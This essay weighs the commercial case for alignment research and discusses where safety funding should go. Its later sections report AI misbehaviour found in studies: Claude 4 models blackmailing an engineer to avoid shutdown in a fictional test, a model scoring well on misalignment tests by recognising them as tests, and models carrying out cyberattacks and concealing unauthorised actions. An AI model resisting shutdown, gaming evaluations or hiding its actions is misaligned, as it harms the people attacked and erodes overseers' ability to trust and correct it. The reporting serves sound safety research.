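Judd Rosenblatt, whose company AE Studio works on alignment, has made the commercial case for alignment research. Rosenblatt (2025), in *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, an opinion article for the Wall Street Journal, called alignment urgent. The blog post *AI* (2025) quotes his claim that RLHF increased the value of AI "by trillions of dollars" by making the same underlying model useful. He also wrote that a nation that learned to keep AI aligned would have AI that fought for its interests. If he is right, even governments and companies that care only about money and power should spend more on alignment.

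Rosenblatt's "trillions" are hard to reproduce. At a US consumer benefit of $183 billion a year, RLHF would have had to bring 90% of that benefit forward by six years to be worth $1 trillion so far, and ChatGPT has been public for only four. If including businesses and other countries made the benefit five times larger, bringing 90% of it forward by 15 months would be enough. That is possible, but only if RLHF had that large an effect and a substitute would have taken that long to arrive. Rosenblatt may instead have meant the market value of AI companies, which includes profits that investors expect in the future. His comparison also leaves out OpenAI's earlier supervised models.

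A LessWrong post, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, makes the argument more carefully. An alignment tax is the extra resources needed to build an aligned system rather than an equally capable unaligned one. The tax is negative if alignment makes the system more capable. The post gives RLHF as an early example, since every leading developer adopted it, probably because they could not compete without it. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which found that alignment training improved the abilities of large models, but that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability.

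One commenter objected that RLHF trains for both helpfulness and harmlessness. If a company told its raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, the model would probably become more useful to many customers, who often complain about refusals. The commenter concluded that the harmlessness training still has a commercial downside, even if RLHF as a whole is profitable. The reply was that RLHF does far more than teach refusals, and that most of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model comes from it. If both are right, RLHF is profitable mainly because it makes models follow instructions, and its profits are poor evidence of what the rest of it is worth.

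Another commenter argued that RLHF can make today's models more useful while safe transformative AI remains much harder to build than dangerous transformative AI. The post's defenders agreed and said they valued only techniques that both make models more useful and narrow that gap in difficulty.

Some of the evidence for the commercial case suggests that alignment can reduce a model's capabilities after all. In *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI*, AE Studio lists methods that it says make models both safer and more useful. One averages a model's weights from before and after RLHF, because RLHF alone had made the model lose some of its abilities. OpenAI had the same problem with InstructGPT.

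If alignment work pays for itself, companies have a reason to fund it themselves. The case for public money then has to rest on reducing risk or on benefits that companies don't capture, which appear to be large based on the surplus estimates.

### Whether useful safety work brings danger closer

Critics of RLHF research argue that its commercial usefulness generates profits that pay for larger models, leaving safety researchers less time to prepare. On this view, a funder should weigh the harm of this acceleration against the research's benefit, and the net value might be negative.

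Christiano replied that withholding RLHF would mostly have postponed progress. People would have underestimated language models for longer, and progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once someone found out what the models could do. Suppose withholding a technique delays its arrival by six months, but companies then make up four of those months because they already have the chips and the base models. Dangerous capabilities would be delayed by only two months, and governments would have lost six months of experience with weaker systems.

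The argument is strongest for techniques that need few resources to add later, as RLHF did. It is weaker for investment. If nobody builds a data centre in 2023 for lack of revenue, it won't appear in 2025 just because a technique does, so some of the delay would last. Christiano himself thought ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI somewhat closer, so he didn't expect the catching up to be complete.

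The experience gained from early release also has to be useful. Public use exposed GPT-4o's flattery and led OpenAI to tighten its release rules. This was a real benefit, but users could see that fault for themselves. Experience with weak systems helps less with faults that appear only in strong ones.

### When safety scores follow general ability

Another objection is that much of what developers call safety progress would have happened anyway. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmark scores with general capabilities across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with general knowledge and reasoning, and with training compute. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as an advance in safety, the practice the title refers to. The researchers propose limiting the term "AI safety research" to goals that are empirically separable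 from general capability.

If a safety score had a correlation of 0.9 with general capability, for instance, differences in capability would account for 81% of the variation in the score, leaving only 19% that could be credited to safety research. Most of the score's improvement would then come from base capability, so counting it under $\Delta p$ in the valuation would overstate what the research achieved.

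A safety score that rises with capability can still measure something that matters. A model that knows more medicine will give fewer dangerous answers to medical questions, and patients benefit whatever the cause. The correlation also can't establish that capability caused the safety gain, because the companies with the most compute tend to spend the most on post-training. If post-training improved both capability and safety scores, they would rise together even though the safety gain came from deliberate work.

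Comparing two versions of one model rules out a stronger base as the explanation. InstructGPT made things up less often than GPT-3, though they shared a base model. But this improvement made the model more useful as well as safer, so it would fail the stricter test of being separable from capability, and customers would have paid for it regardless.

### Commercial success as evidence of safety

Customers judge a model by how well it handles everyday use. Suppose 90% of safe models would sell well, and so would 80% of unsafe ones, because the unsafe models fail only in unusual situations. Someone who thought a model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and then saw it sell well, should raise the probability that it is safe only from 50% to 53%.

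In a fictional test, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traced this behaviour mainly to gaps in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chat-based RLHF, without examples of the model using tools. It was enough for models that people mostly talked to, but it did not carry over to a model acting as an agent. Claude Code, an agent that uses these models, was selling very well at the time.

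Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in scenarios much like the tests. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

A very different set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, worked just as well with a twenty-eighth as much text. The advice looks nothing like the tests, so a good result is better evidence of a general improvement. This version of the model also did best on a broader automated audit. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, since the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

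Training directly on test-like scenarios can make a model look safer than it is. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that Sonnet 4.5 also scored 0% on tests of misalignment partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the score rose to roughly 8%. A company that stopped testing after the 0% score would have reduced its chance of noticing the problem more than it had reduced the problem itself, which is how $\Delta p$ can turn negative.

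Later evidence on how well alignment training generalises is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is more than narrow training on a test would achieve. But Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, said in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The team had found that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

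The two findings are compatible because Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers had already described and could measure, whereas Lindsey's team investigates what goes wrong in fully trained models. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve many more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so reading that reasoning may reveal less. These faults occur in some of the most advanced models on sale, even though the companies that make them have strong commercial reasons to tune them well.

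### What to fund next

RLHF's history can mislead people who are choosing a new project, because past research on a technique can be worth billions even when further research on it is worth almost nothing. In 2017, when many researchers dismissed human feedback as too expensive, a grant to Christiano's team could have brought the method forward by months or years. A similar grant today would add little to the large budgets that companies already spend on post-training.

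This is the basis of the argument that outside money should go to safety work that doesn't sell. Suppose one project would reduce the probability of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points for every year it is in use, and a company would do it anyway six months later. A donor who pays for it now buys a reduction of 0.005 points. Another project is half as effective, but nobody else would do it for ten years. Paying for that one buys a reduction of 0.05 points, ten times as much.

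Companies have the weakest incentive to prepare for systems they aren't yet selling. evhub (2025) wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a post adapted from an internal Anthropic document, that most current models seemed "pretty well aligned" but that he remained very worried about future ones. *Returning to ARC*, about the Alignment Research Center, gives a reason for such worry. Many current methods stop working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, and these methods could all fail at around the same stage, possibly before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Customers can't yet reward a company for solving that problem.

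Commercial appeal is not a reason to reject a project. Human feedback became the most commercially successful idea to come out of safety research, and a rule against funding anything that might sell would have excluded it in 2017. A better test is whether someone else would do the work soon and to a high enough standard. Companies may stop once customers are satisfied, which could be far too early. Transformer reports the AI researcher Stuart Russell's view that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risk levels people accept from nuclear reactors, and that they won't do so without regulation. For safety work that sells, regulation that raises the required standard may therefore achieve more than a grant.

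The list of neglected work is also changing quickly. Chen and colleagues asked 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on the same faults as their AI agents, and the agents' best methods beat all of the researchers' methods. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. The agents had benchmarks to check whether a method worked, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip. If that kind of work is becoming easy to automate, human researchers can contribute more by working on faults that nobody yet knows how to measure.
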